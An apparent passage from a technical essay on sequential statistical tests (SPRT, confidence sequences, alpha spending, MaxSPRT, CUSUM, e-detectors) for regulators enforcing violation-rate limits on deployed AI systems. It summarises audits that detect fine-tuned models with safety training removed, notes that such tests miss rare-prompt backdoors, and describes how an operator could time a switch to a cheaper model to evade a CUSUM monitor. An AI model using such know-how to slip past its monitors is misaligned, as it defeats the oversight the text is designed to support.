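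With this version, the inspector will eventually detect any constant rate above the limit, but the wait can be long. At 1.2 per 1,000, it averages more than 300,000 observations, which is over a decade of reviewing at 500 a week. An adaptive estimate closes the gap between p0 and p1 in principle, but a regulator with an ordinary budget still has to accept that it won't catch small excesses.

### Confidence sequences

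A finding of breach indicates that the rate is above the limit but not by how much, which may affect the penalty. A confidence sequence gives a range of plausible rates, updated after every observation. With a 99% confidence sequence, the probability is at least 99% that all of these ranges contain the true rate. An ordinary 99% confidence interval has that probability of containing the true rate only at a single sample size chosen in advance.

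The inspector builds one by playing many games at once. For each candidate rate r, one game has odds that are fair at r, and the inspector bets that the true rate is twice as high. In a companion game, the inspector bets that it is half as high. A candidate drops out when the money in either of its games reaches 200, which allows a risk of half a percent on each side. The remaining candidates form the range. For rare violations, its lower end is close to

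(0.693 × violations − 5.3) / observations

A record with 30 violations in 12,000 observations has an observed rate of 2.5 per 1,000. The confidence sequence runs from about 1.3 to 4.3 per 1,000. If the sample size of 12,000 had been fixed in advance, an ordinary 99% interval would run from about 1.5 to 3.9. The confidence sequence is wider because it must stay valid no matter when someone looks at the data.

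If the upper end falls below 1 per 1,000, the operator has positive evidence that the system has complied so far, assuming that its rate has been constant. The open-ended test can't provide this evidence. Even if the inspector devotes the whole 1% to the upper end, a system at half the limit needs about 30,000 observations on average before the upper end falls below the limit, which is more than a year of reviewing.

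### The price compared with the SPRT

Ramdas and Wang want a measure of evidence that keeps its meaning at any stopping time, and they treat the decision as secondary. They contrast this with Wald's aim, which was to reach a quick decision with two known error risks and one planned stopping rule. For a simple choice between p0 and p1, both approaches lead to the same likelihood ratio, but an inspector using an open-ended test doesn't have to plan an end or fix beta.

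In the running example, the figures compare as follows. Those for the adaptive test are rough, and they use the smoothed estimate described above.

| | SPRT | Open-ended, p1 fixed at 2 per 1,000 | Open-ended, adaptive estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length for a system at 2 per 1,000 | 10,400 | 12,500 | about 15,000 |
| Chance of eventually finding that system in breach | 90% | 100% | 100% |
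| Chance of eventually finding a system at 1.2 per 1,000 in breach | under 10% | under 10% | 100% |
| Average length for a system at the limit | 7,200 | usually no end | usually no end |

At 500 reviews a week, the open-ended test with a fixed p1 takes about four weeks longer than the SPRT for a system at twice the limit. Much of the extra time is spent on the tenth of cases in which an inspector using the SPRT would have stopped and missed the breach. The delay seems acceptable for permanent monitoring, but less so for an agency that must free its staff for the next case, since a compliant system could occupy them indefinitely.

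The agency can still stop when its money runs out. The risk of a false finding stays at 1%, but the risk of missing a breach depends on when the agency stops. An inspector who stops at 17,000 observations would miss a system at twice the limit roughly one time in five, compared with one in ten for the fixed-sample test. The fixed-sample test is therefore the better choice when the inspector knows the end date in advance.

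A small part of the delay comes from overshoot, which again keeps the true false-finding risk below 1%. A test that used the full 1% could finish about 600 observations sooner on average. Fischer and Ramdas enlarged the steps and saved 3.4% to 11.8% of the observations in simulations with normally distributed data and a fixed alternative, and up to 13.9% with an adaptive estimate. The gain shrinks when each observation carries little evidence, as nearly every clean one does here.

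### Detecting that a model has changed

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI systems, though mostly to questions other than whether a rate exceeds a limit. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test of whether a model still behaves like the version that a regulator certified. The test sends the same prompts to both versions and scores each answer from 0 to 1 for some behavior, such as toxicity. A small neural network, trained only on earlier batches, then bets on how the two sets of scores will differ.

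Requiring exact equality would be too strict, because harmless changes also shift a model's behavior slightly. The researchers therefore added a tolerance, epsilon, and divided the bettor's money by e^epsilon after every prompt. At their strictest nonzero setting, 0.0038, the bettor loses about a third of the money every 100 prompts unless the models differ enough to offset this. They chose that figure by measuring how much the behavior of one model, Llama 3, changed when they adjusted only its sampling settings.

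To test detection, they fine-tuned three small open models to remove their safety training and saved ten altered versions of each. With alpha at 5% and the tolerance at zero, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 4%. They also trained Llama 3 on tasks unrelated to safety. One version, trained on a mixture that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, became more toxic than a model deliberately tuned to refuse less.

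The method suits a regulator who has certified one version and wants to detect later changes with little testing. It can't enforce a behavior-rate limit by itself, because a model that was over the limit when certified and hasn't changed since would pass. The tolerance is also large compared with the rates of rare violations. With yes-or-no scoring, a rise from 1 to 2 violations per 1,000 would count as a distance of less than 0.001, well within the 0.0038 allowed for a change of sampling settings. Richter and colleagues warn that the test is not designed to find highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor triggered only by a rare prompt.

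*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar ratio to judge a single task while an agent is still working on it. Another model scores each step, and the method flags the run once the scores look sufficiently more like those of failed runs than of successful ones. The ratio has to be estimated from past runs, so the threshold of 1/alpha no longer carries a guarantee. The method instead sets its threshold from a separate sample of successful runs. On one dataset, stopping the flagged runs preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens. The method's false-alarm risk applies to each successful run, so a busy service would still generate many false flags, and counting flags would not give the failure rate.

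### Sequential fairness audits

A fairness audit is closer to enforcing a limit, because the auditor has to decide whether a measured gap exceeds a permitted one. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tested classifiers that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The permitted gap between men and women in the rate of positive predictions was 5 percentage points. Each audit could use up to 4,000 queries and was repeated 20 times.

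With true gaps of about 17 points, the audit found a violation every time, after about 200 queries on average. With gaps of about 9 points, it took around 2,400 queries and was inconclusive in 25% to 30% of runs. The audit also compared how often the classifiers recognized men and women who really did earn that much. Those gaps were about 8 points, and 70% to 80% of runs ended without a decision, although a fixed-sample check of all 3,362 available cases gave the right answer every time. This matches the running example, where systems just over the limit take by far the longest to catch.

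These audits are sequential but not anytime-valid. Pitsiorlas and colleagues use Wald's boundaries with a statistic that compares the best-fitting rates on each side of the tolerance, and they estimate those rates from the same data they are testing. In the betting game, that would mean choosing the bet after seeing the result, so they claim no exact error guarantee. One compliant classifier failed 2 of its 20 audits, against a nominal risk of 5%. Twenty audits are too few to establish that the true risk is above 5%, but a regulator should not base a finding with legal consequences on such a test when an inspector can get an error guarantee by estimating the rates from earlier observations only.

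### Hunting for failures

Human auditors rarely sample at random. They try something, notice a weakness and test it further. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this way of working. Its null hypothesis is that the system meets a minimum standard in every subgroup that makes up at least a given share of inputs (5% in the paper's experiments). The auditor uses all earlier results to choose a subgroup, draws a case from it at random, and bets that the system will fail more often than the standard allows. If the null is true, no choice of subgroup gives the auditor an advantage, so the auditor's wealth from these bets is an e-process.

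An auditor may need many attempts to find a weak spot, and the early losses would reduce the total. The most successful version of the test therefore splits the starting money among bets that begin at different times and estimates the failure rate as it goes.

Zhou and colleagues also test the auditor's claim that the search will find a failure within a set budget. Rejecting that claim means the system has passed this audit. They prove that no anytime-valid test can usefully reject the claim before the budget runs out, because the auditor might still find a failure on the next attempt. A pass shows that the system is sound everywhere only if the search would reliably have found any weak subgroup.

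Their first experiment used simulated answers to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In some versions, the simulated system did worse on chemistry, especially at higher levels of education. Across 100 simulation runs for each method, the adaptive auditor found this weakness far more often than auditors who had fixed their sampling beforehand. Those auditors frequently passed the flawed system. An auditor told where the weakness lay could reach a finding after 15 to 25 observations, which is the source of the claim that about 20 can be enough. An auditor who has to search for the weakness should expect to need more.

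The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems and substance use, from clinical notes. People had already checked its output on 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% by category. The researchers set the standard at 83%. Their adaptive auditor learned to focus on the weak categories, and the best version of the test needed fewer notes than any other except one that was given the weak categories in advance.

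The system in that experiment failed the audit even though its overall agreement rate was above the standard, because the audit checks whether any sizeable subgroup falls short. An inspector therefore can't use such a search to enforce a limit on the overall rate. Zhou and colleagues state that a sample chosen for its difficulty cannot support conclusions about average performance.

In the running example, suppose that 5% of a system's conversations concern medication, and that violations occur in 1 in 100 of these and 1 in 10,000 of the rest. The overall rate is about 0.6 per 1,000, well within the limit. An inspector who discovers the weakness and samples only conversations about medication will reach the threshold of 100 after about 800 observations. If the inspector samples at random from all conversations, the chance of ever reaching the threshold is below 1 in 10,000.

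The 800 observations are good evidence that the system handles medication badly, and a regulator may well want to act on them. But the regulator can call the result a breach only if the rule applies the limit to each subgroup separately. If the limit applies to the overall rate, the inspector can use the search to decide what needs fixing but must base any finding of breach on a random sample of all conversations.

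## Testing at scheduled reviews

If the operator of an AI system files a report every quarter, the inspector can test only four times a year, when each batch of observations arrives. A group-sequential design handles this situation by fixing the number of tests, or "looks", in advance and keeping the probability of wrongly declaring a compliant system in breach at or below alpha across all the looks combined. Because the looks share this limit, their thresholds have to be stricter than in a single test.

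In 1978, Pocock gave practical reasons for testing at scheduled reviews. Organizers of cancer trials commonly analyzed their results every four to six months, often before a meeting, and were too busy to watch the data constantly. He knew of no cancer trial that had successfully used a fully sequential design.

### Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries

Pocock's boundary uses the same threshold at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published an alternative in 1979 that starts extremely strict and relaxes at later looks. The table gives both for five evenly spaced looks and an overall two-sided false-alarm risk of 5%. The thresholds apply to the standardized excess. A single test at the same level would use 1.96.

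| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | O'Brien-Fleming threshold as a p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 4.1% |

Pocock's threshold of 2.41 corresponds to a p-value of 1.58% at each look. The O'Brien-Fleming threshold at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k), which requires roughly the same number of excess violations at every look. That number is very large for a small early sample but modest for the full one. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* likens the O'Brien-Fleming design to a Bayesian analysis with an exceptionally strong negative prior. In an inspection, that would mean starting out nearly convinced that the system complies.

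An inspector using Pocock's boundary therefore has a real chance of an early finding, but the final review is less sensitive than an ordinary test. An excess of 2.2 standard errors would be significant in an ordinary test but falls short of Pocock's threshold. Under the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, an early finding requires a very large breach, and the final review is almost as sensitive as a single test.

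The choice of boundary can decide a case. Pocock illustrated his method with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, analyzed five times. At the last analysis, tumors had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The standardized difference of 2.06 fell short of his threshold, and he called the result interesting but inconclusive. The same result would have narrowly exceeded the O'Brien-Fleming threshold of 2.04. A regulator has to pick the boundary before seeing any data, or the losing side will reasonably suspect that the result guided the choice.

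Pocock's boundary also needs a larger maximum sample. In *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials*, a reanalysis of a multiple myeloma trial with three looks, the maximum is 503 events under a Pocock plan and 393 under an O'Brien-Fleming plan. According to Spotify's *Sequential testing*, a guide to the company's software for product experiments, O'Brien-Fleming typically needs 1% to 5% more data than a fixed-sample test.

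One trial can use both types of threshold. *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, the protocol for a trial of chloroquine, hydroxychloroquine and lopinavir/ritonavir, set Pocock-type thresholds of about 2.37 for harm at each of three interim looks and O'Brien-Fleming-type thresholds of 4.33, 2.96 and 2.36 for benefit. The stated reason for the difference was that the study did not aim to prove definitive harm. By the same reasoning, a regulator could use the Pocock type for a temporary restriction and the O'Brien-Fleming type for a penalty.

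### Alpha spending

Both boundaries assume that the inspector knows the number and spacing of the looks. But reports arrive late, and batches vary in size. In 1983 the statisticians Gordon Lan and David DeMets replaced the fixed list of thresholds with a spending function, which sets in advance the total alpha the inspector may use by the time a given fraction of the planned observations has arrived. At each look, the inspector calculates the threshold from the data received so far and the alpha still available. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* explains that the number and timing of looks can then change during the trial, provided the spending function was specified beforehand.

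Suppose the inspector receives 5,000 randomly drawn conversations each quarter from a system with a limit of 1 in 1,000. Staff need ten weeks to review them at 500 a week, which leaves about three weeks for checking doubtful cases. The plan covers four quarters, or 20,000 conversations. The simplest spending function divides the 1% evenly, with 0.25% for each review.

A system at the limit would produce five violations in the first quarter on average. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, it has a 0.55% chance of producing 12 or more and a 0.20% chance of producing 13 or more. The allowance is 0.25%, so the cutoff is 13. By the second review, the allowance has grown to 0.5%. The chance of reaching 20 violations by then, without having reached 13 at the first review, is 0.28%. This brings the total for the two reviews to 0.48%, whereas a cutoff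 of 19 would bring it to about 0.8%, so the second cutoff is 20. The inspector finds the later cutoffs in the same way, excluding records that would already have led to a finding.

The table compares this plan with one that uses an O'Brien-Fleming-type spending function. Each percentage is the chance that the inspector has found a system in breach by that review if the system's true rate is twice the limit.

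| Observations so far | Violations expected at the limit | Cutoff, even spending | Breach found by then | Cutoff, O'Brien-Fleming type | Breach found by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 13 | 21% | 21 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 20 | 54% | 24 | 21% |
| 15,000 | 15 | 27 | 76% | 28 | 67% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 33 | 90% | 32 | 92% |

Even spending looks much better here. It lowers the chance of detection by the end of the year by about two percentage points but more than doubles the chance of a finding by midyear. For a system at twice the limit, the test ends after about 12,500 observations on average, compared with about 15,600 under O'Brien-Fleming-type spending.

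The cutoffs should be calculated exactly because violations are so few. The normal approximation would have set the first cutoff at 12, which carries more than twice the allowed risk. Silva and Kulldorff (2026) maintain free software that calculates exact cutoffs for Poisson and yes-or-no data without requiring the batch sizes in advance. For example, if the second report came late and brought the total to 12,000, the inspector could have spent 0.6% by then, and the cutoff would be 23 instead of 20.

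Review dates may move for reasons unrelated to the results. If an inspector calls an extra review because the count looks bad, the exact guarantee no longer holds, since the thresholds are calculated for review dates that don't depend on the data.

### Vaccine and drug surveillance

Regulators' longest-running and largest-scale use of sequential tests is monitoring vaccines and drugs already on the market for side effects. This is similar to enforcing a behavior-rate limit because harmful events are rare, data keep arriving, and the product remains in use during the test.

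The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, began by applying Wald's SPRT to weekly data. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, an early trial run compared two types of pertussis vaccine and got the opposite of the expected result for seizures. The likely cause was a rise in recorded seizures as data collection improved. The project later adopted the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), developed by the biostatistician Martin Kulldorff and colleagues. *Real-time vaccine safety surveillance for the early detection of adverse events* describes an early use of MaxSPRT to monitor a new meningococcal vaccine with weekly data from eight health plans.

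An SPRT user has to choose one alternative rate. MaxSPRT avoids this by using whichever rate above the baseline best fits the data so far. If c is the number of events and μ is the number expected under the null, the log-evidence is

(μ − c) + c × ln(c/μ), whenever c is greater than μ

For an AI system, μ is the number of observations times the limit. The invented record of 16 violations in 6,580 observations gives μ = 6.58 and log-evidence of 4.8.

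The best-fitting rate depends on the same data the test is judging, so Ville's inequality doesn't limit false alarms, and on an endless record even a harmless vaccine would eventually trigger a signal. MaxSPRT therefore sets an upper limit on surveillance, T, measured in events expected under the null. With T fixed, statisticians can calculate the exact threshold that keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give thresholds of 3.63 for T = 20 and 4.32 for T = 1,000. The threshold rises with T because longer surveillance allows more chances for a false alarm.

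In the running example, T = 20 corresponds to 20,000 observations. Kulldorff and Silva's figures then imply that the test has a 92% chance of catching a system whose rate is twice the limit. When it catches such a system, it takes about 7,000 observations on average. At 1.5 times the limit, the chance of catching the system is only 45%. These figures are for a test with a 5% risk of a false finding, and a test with a 1% risk would be slower.

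Without a minimum number of events, one violation within the first nine conversations would be enough for a finding, which no agency would want to defend. Kulldorff and Silva found that requiring at least three events raises the chance of catching a doubled rate from 92.1% to 93.6% and slightly shortens the average wait. This is possible because giving up findings based on one or two events lets the designer lower the threshold for all the others.

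The method has a fair record on known risks. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a test on six years of records from about eight million insured people, where MaxSPRT found the known side effects of four out of five drugs and raised no signal for two negative control drugs. Leite (2018) reviewed 31 near real-time vaccine surveillance systems and found that the Poisson version of MaxSPRT was the most common test, at 44%. The method is still used, for example in the monthly tests in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*.

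Increases in risk are still hard to detect when the event is rare. *Sequential and SequentialDesign* (Maro, Fireman and colleagues, 2018), a set of slides for a workshop on these methods, describes a British trial run that looked for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, after flu vaccination. Each of the two seasons covered about half a million doses, but the chance of detecting a doubled risk was only about 25%, and it passed 80% only when the risk was at least four times as high.

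Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* that bias in observational health records can also make the true risk of a false finding differ from the stated risk, even after researchers control for known confounders. An inspector enforcing a behavior-rate limit avoids part of this problem because the limit serves as the baseline, so a random sample of conversations needs no comparison group. *Early Detection of Treatments Side Effect* (2024) proposes the same simplification for vaccines, testing the rate of a side effect directly against a maximum tolerable probability. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2021 plan for anaphylaxis, by contrast, compared the rate with a control baseline.

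### Continuous and scheduled looks compared

In *Continuous versus group sequential analysis for post-market drug and vaccine safety surveillance*, Silva and Kulldorff prove that for every group-sequential design there is a continuous one that is uniformly better. For example, if the cutoff at the second review is 20 violations and the twentieth arrives three weeks before the review, an inspector watching continuously could announce the same finding immediately, with the same risk of error. They conclude that surveillance systems should obtain data as often as possible and test whenever new data arrive.

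Maro and colleagues give figures for designs with a 90% chance of detecting a doubled risk and a 5% chance of a false finding. They measure length in adverse events, including those in the comparison group.

| | Continuous | Four looks | Two looks | One look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average events before a signal | 44.2 | 50.4 | 57.5 | 78 |
| Maximum events if there is no signal | 112 | 92 | 84 | 78 |

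Going from one look to four gives most of the gain in speed, and going from four to continuous monitoring saves only another 12%. Continuous monitoring also lengthens the plan by 22% when the product is safe. Kulldorff and Silva consider that the least important drawback, because a surveillance system that is already running can continue cheaply. Their argument is weaker for AI systems if people have to read every sampled conversation, because reviewing a compliant operator's record then takes as much labor as reviewing a noncompliant one's.

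### Labels that change after the test

Silva and Kulldorff's proof assumes that recorded events never change. In practice, a second reviewer may decide that a conversation marked as a violation was harmless. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) gives an example of how much one correction can matter. If the vaccine is harmless, each adverse event has a one-in-three chance of falling in the risk period after vaccination. The probability that all four of four events fall in that period is then 1.2%, low enough for a signal. If a corrected date moves one of them out, the relevant probability is that of three or more events in the period, which is 11%.

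In simulations with Poisson data and a nominal risk of 5%, one wrongly counted event raised the risk of a false finding to 8.5%, and three raised it to 17%. The proposed remedy is to decide beforehand how many counted events might later prove false and make the cutoffs stricter by that margin. When the margin matched the actual number of errors, the risk stayed close to 5%.

In the running example, a margin of two violations raises the quarterly cutoffs to 15, 22, 29 and 35, and raises the chance of missing a system at twice the limit from about 10% to 18%. It seems better to spend the last three weeks of each quarter giving every suspected violation a second reading, since there will usually be only a few dozen. Having time for this check is the best argument for scheduled reviews, because a company can challenge a finding based on the previous day's unverified labels far more easily than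 one based on a closed and checked quarter.

### Choosing between a schedule and an open-ended test

A schedule also makes the workload predictable, because the agency knows that it will review at most 20,000 conversations a year and that the case will end. Knowing the end in advance also makes the test somewhat more sensitive. If the inspector cut off the anytime-valid test with a fixed alternative at 20,000 observations, it would miss a system at twice the limit roughly 15% of the time, compared with about 10% for the schedule with even spending.

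The worst drawback of scheduled reviews is that they detect severe breaches late. A system that misbehaves once in 100 interactions would produce about 50 violations in the first quarterly sample, almost four times the cutoff, but the inspector would find out only at the end of the quarter. The SPRT would detect the breach within two weeks. At ten million conversations a day, the system would commit more than seven million further violations in the eleven weeks between the two detection dates.

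The other drawback is that the plan ends while the operator's duty continues. After the fourth review, the whole 1% has been used up, and the inspector needs a new plan with a new allowance. Renewing the plan every year brings back the accumulating risk of restarted tests, and an operator whose violations are split between two plans could escape detection. OHDSI (2024), a network for research on health data, calls MaxSPRT's need for an analysis plan fixed in advance "very inconvenient".

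Testing at scheduled reviews is better if the law is organized around reporting periods, the data come in batches, and someone must verify the labels before the agency acts. An anytime-valid test is better if the agency has direct access to logs or wants to be free to investigate more closely after a complaint, or if a severe breach would do serious harm before the next report.

An agency with both kinds of access can divide the false-finding risk between them. It could give 0.2% to an open-ended test of the incoming observations, with a threshold of 500 instead of 100, and 0.8% to the quarterly reviews. The combined risk is then at most 1%. The quarterly cutoffs become 14, 20, 27 and 34, with only the first and last rising, each by one. The open-ended test would take about 1,100 observations, or a little over two weeks, to detect the system that misbehaves once in 100 interactions.

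## CUSUM and the detection of a rate that rises later

The tests described so far work best when a system's rate stays the same. A deployed system may comply for months and then get worse, and the long compliant stretch makes the later breach harder to detect.

In the running example, a system exactly at the limit loses 0.000307 of log-evidence per observation on average. After 20,000 observations, or forty weeks of reviewing, the total in the open-ended test is near −6.1. If the rate then doubles, the total rises by 0.000387 per observation, so it takes about 15,900 observations to get back to zero. The total reaches the threshold of 4.61 about 28,400 observations after the doubling, which is more than a year of reviewing. A system at twice the limit from the first day would reach it after 12,500.

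A lower early rate makes the delay longer. If the system ran at half the limit for those 20,000 observations, the total would stand near −13.1, and the climb back to zero would take about 33,800 observations. An operator could therefore keep the rate low at launch and later exceed the limit for longer before the test detected it.

### Page's recursion

In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy for factory inspection, the cumulative sum chart or CUSUM. The inspector adds up log-evidence as before but never lets the total fall below zero:

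W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + increment), starting from W(0) = 0

The inspector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. The increments are the same as in the SPRT.

In the invented record below, the inspector updates both totals after every 1,000 observations.

| Observations so far | Violations in the latest 1,000 | Plain log-evidence | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 1 | −1.31 | 0 |
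| 3,000 | 3 | −0.23 | 1.08 |
| 4,000 | 0 | −1.23 | 0.08 |
| 5,000 | 1 | −1.54 | 0 |
| 6,000 | 4 | +0.24 | 1.78 |
| 7,000 | 2 | +0.63 | 2.16 |
| 8,000 | 5 | +3.09 | 4.63 |

Suppose eight inspectors had each run an ordinary test on this record, one starting with each batch. Their final totals would be 3.09, 4.10, 4.40, 3.32, 4.32, 4.63, 2.86 and 2.47. The highest, 4.63, belongs to the inspector who started after observation 5,000, and it equals the CUSUM. The highest total always equals the CUSUM while the CUSUM is above zero, because, as *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) shows, the CUSUM is the height of the plain total above its lowest point so far. Here the plain total is 3.09 and its lowest point was −1.54, so the CUSUM is 3.09 − (−1.54) = 4.63. A single running calculation therefore replaces a separate test for every possible starting point.

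The last time the CUSUM was at zero is also a rough estimate of when the rate rose, so the inspector can look for a cause in the operator's logs from around that time.

### Average run length

The drawback of CUSUM is a weaker guarantee. The open-ended test has at most a 1% chance of ever finding a compliant system in breach. CUSUM in effect starts a new test at every observation, so, like an SPRT that is restarted forever, it is certain to eventually raise an alarm on a compliant system unless that system never commits a violation.

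The designer can only control how long CUSUM takes to raise an alarm. The usual measure is the average run length, the expected number of observations before an alarm. It should be long for a compliant system and short once the rate has risen.

A CUSUM with threshold h has an average run length of at least e^h for any compliant system. This follows from the betting game. Suppose a new gambler joins before every observation with 1 unit of money and bets against compliance until the CUSUM raises an alarm. If the system complies, no gambler profits on average, so together they finish with no more, on average, than they brought, which is one unit per observation. At the alarm, the richest gambler has at least e^h units, so the average number of observations must be at least e^h.

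If a regulator will tolerate one false alarm per million observations, this bound gives h = ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. The standard first-order formula for the detection delay divides h by the average gain per observation. If the rate rises to twice the limit, the delay is 13.8/0.000387, or about 35,700 observations, which takes about 71 weeks to review at 500 a week.

Nobody should set the threshold that way for rare violations, because the bound is extremely loose. Tang and Han (2023), in *An CUSUM Test with Observation-Adjusted Control Limits in Change Detection*, simulated a CUSUM on normally distributed data and found that a threshold of 5.07 gave an average run length of about 1,000, where the bound promises only 160. The gap is far wider in the running example. Gamblers who join a few observations apart win and lose together almost every time, so the bound counts thousands of nearly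 identical bets as separate chances of a false alarm. Treating violations as a Poisson process, one can calculate the run lengths directly:

| Threshold h | Run length promised by the bound | Average run length at the limit | Average delay at twice the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 20 | 69,000 | 5,900 |
| 4.61 | 100 | 390,000 | 10,000 |
| 5.52 | 250 | 1 million | 12,300 |
| 13.8 | 1 million | 4 billion | 33,800 |

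A threshold of 5.52 is enough for one false alarm per million observations, and it cuts the delay by almost two thirds. The delays in the table are for a total that starts from zero, which is the worst case because earlier violations that still count can only raise the starting total.

A million observations take 38 years to review at 500 a week, so an agency watching twenty systems, all exactly at the limit, would face a false alarm about every two years. Systems well within the limit add almost no false alarms. At half the limit, the same threshold gives an average run length of more than two billion observations.

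The delay also depends heavily on how far the rate rises. With the threshold at 5.52, a jump to 10 per 1,000 takes about 1,000 observations, or two weeks, to detect, while a rise to 1.5 per 1,000 takes about 38,000. Tang and Han's CUSUM similarly needed about 10 observations to detect the shift it was designed for and 148 to detect one a quarter as large.

### The optimality results

Comparing detection schemes is harder than comparing tests, because the delay depends on when the change happens and on what the record looked like just before. No scheme has the shortest delay in every case. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging each scheme by its worst-case delay, which is the average delay after a change at the worst possible moment, following the worst possible record. He showed that among all schemes with at least a given average run length, the CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay to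 first order (Bartroff and Tartakovsky 2024, *Beyond boundaries*). This means that the ratio of its delay to the best possible one approaches 1 as the required run length grows. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by this criterion for every run length, provided the threshold is set to give exactly that run length.

Lorden's criterion seems appropriate for enforcement, although some statisticians find it too pessimistic because a change rarely happens just when the earlier data would delay detection most. Veeravalli and Banerjee report a later result by Moustakides that the criterion describes an adversary who can see the data and times the change accordingly. An operator who knows which conversations the inspector has sampled could do this by switching to a cheaper, less careful model when the total is at zero.

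Both theorems assume that the rates before and after the change are known. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, drop that assumption. They prove that, to first order, the shortest possible delay is the logarithm of the required run length divided by a measure of how far the new rate is from the nearest compliant rate. They also prove that a suitable scheme achieves this delay for bounded data. So, to first order, an inspector who doesn't know the new rate in advance can detect the change as quickly as one who does. But first-order results apply to extremely long run lengths, and in the running example the first-order delay is almost three times the true one.

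### Adding up the starting points

A CUSUM follows only the richest gambler. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which dates from the 1960s, instead adds up the money of all of them:

R(t) = (1 + R(t−1)) × (likelihood ratio of the new observation), starting from R(0) = 0

The inspector raises an alarm when the total, R, reaches a threshold B. The betting argument applies almost exactly here because it concerns the total itself. With B at one million, the average run length when the violation rate is at the limit is between one and two million observations, because a single violation can at most roughly double the total. When the rate is twice the limit, the delay is roughly 14,000 observations, compared with 33,800 for a CUSUM whose threshold is set using the same proof.

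*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extends both procedures to data that need not be independent or follow a known distribution. An e-detector is a nonnegative running quantity. Under the null, its expected value is at most the expected number of observations so far, no matter when one stops. One can build an e-detector by starting a new e-process at every moment and taking the sum or the maximum of these processes. Raising an alarm when the e-detector reaches B guarantees an average run length of at least B, under the same condition on the violation rate as in the open-ended test.

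Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when no one can calculate a tighter threshold for the maximum, because the sum always gives the earlier alarm at the same threshold. This is good advice for an inspector who expects a challenge in court. A CUSUM with its threshold at 5.52 is slightly faster, but the calculation of its run length assumes that observations are independent and the rate is constant, and an operator's expert could dispute both assumptions.

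A rule can also have a long average run length despite many early false alarms. Tang and Han propose faster alternatives to the CUSUM with the same average run length of about 1,000 when nothing has changed. One of them detects a small shift in 7 observations instead of 439 if the shift is there from the start. But that rule raises an alarm as soon as the running average of the data reaches a level just below normal, so with no change it would raise a false alarm on the very first observation about half the time. A few very long runs bring the average up to 1,000.

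*Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that e-detectors rule this out. With threshold B, the chance of a false alarm within the first t observations is at most t/B. If B is one million, the chance is at most 2.6% in the first year of reviewing. A regulator who writes a monitoring rule should ask for this bound explicitly, because requiring only an average run length would allow rules like the one above.

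The inspector can also give each new gambler a smaller stake, so that all the stakes together never exceed 1 unit. Shin and colleagues point out that this again limits the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm, as in the open-ended test, but makes the delay grow with the age of the record. Suppose the inspector starts a new test every 5,000 observations and gives the k-th test a stake of 1/(k(k+1)). If the rate doubles after 20,000 observations, the fifth test starts with 1/30 of a unit and must multiply it by 3,000 to reach 100. That takes about 21,300 observations, compared with 28,400 for a single total that still carries credit from before the rate rose.

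### Heart transplants at St George's

Real records rarely show a single clean change, and when they don't, different methods can disagree. St George's Hospital in London suspended heart transplants in September 2000 over concern about deaths. Newspapers reported that 80% of the last ten patients had died. *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates* (Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues, 2004) then applied seven tests to all 371 transplants since 1986, using a benchmark of 15% for deaths within 30 days. Over the whole series, 79 patients (21%) had died.

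| Test | First signal, at operation | Signal at the end of the series? | Chance of a false alarm somewhere in the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mortality differs from 15% | 16 | Yes | 17% |
| Average mortality above 20% | 19 | No | 28% |
| Eight deaths in any ten operations | 230 | No | 0.2% |
| Five deaths in a row | 230 | No | 2.3% |
| SPRT, 15% against 20% | 56 | Yes | 5% |
| CUSUM | 57 | Yes | 11% |
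| Risk-adjusted chart (CRAM) | 104, for a *fall* in deaths | No | 25% |

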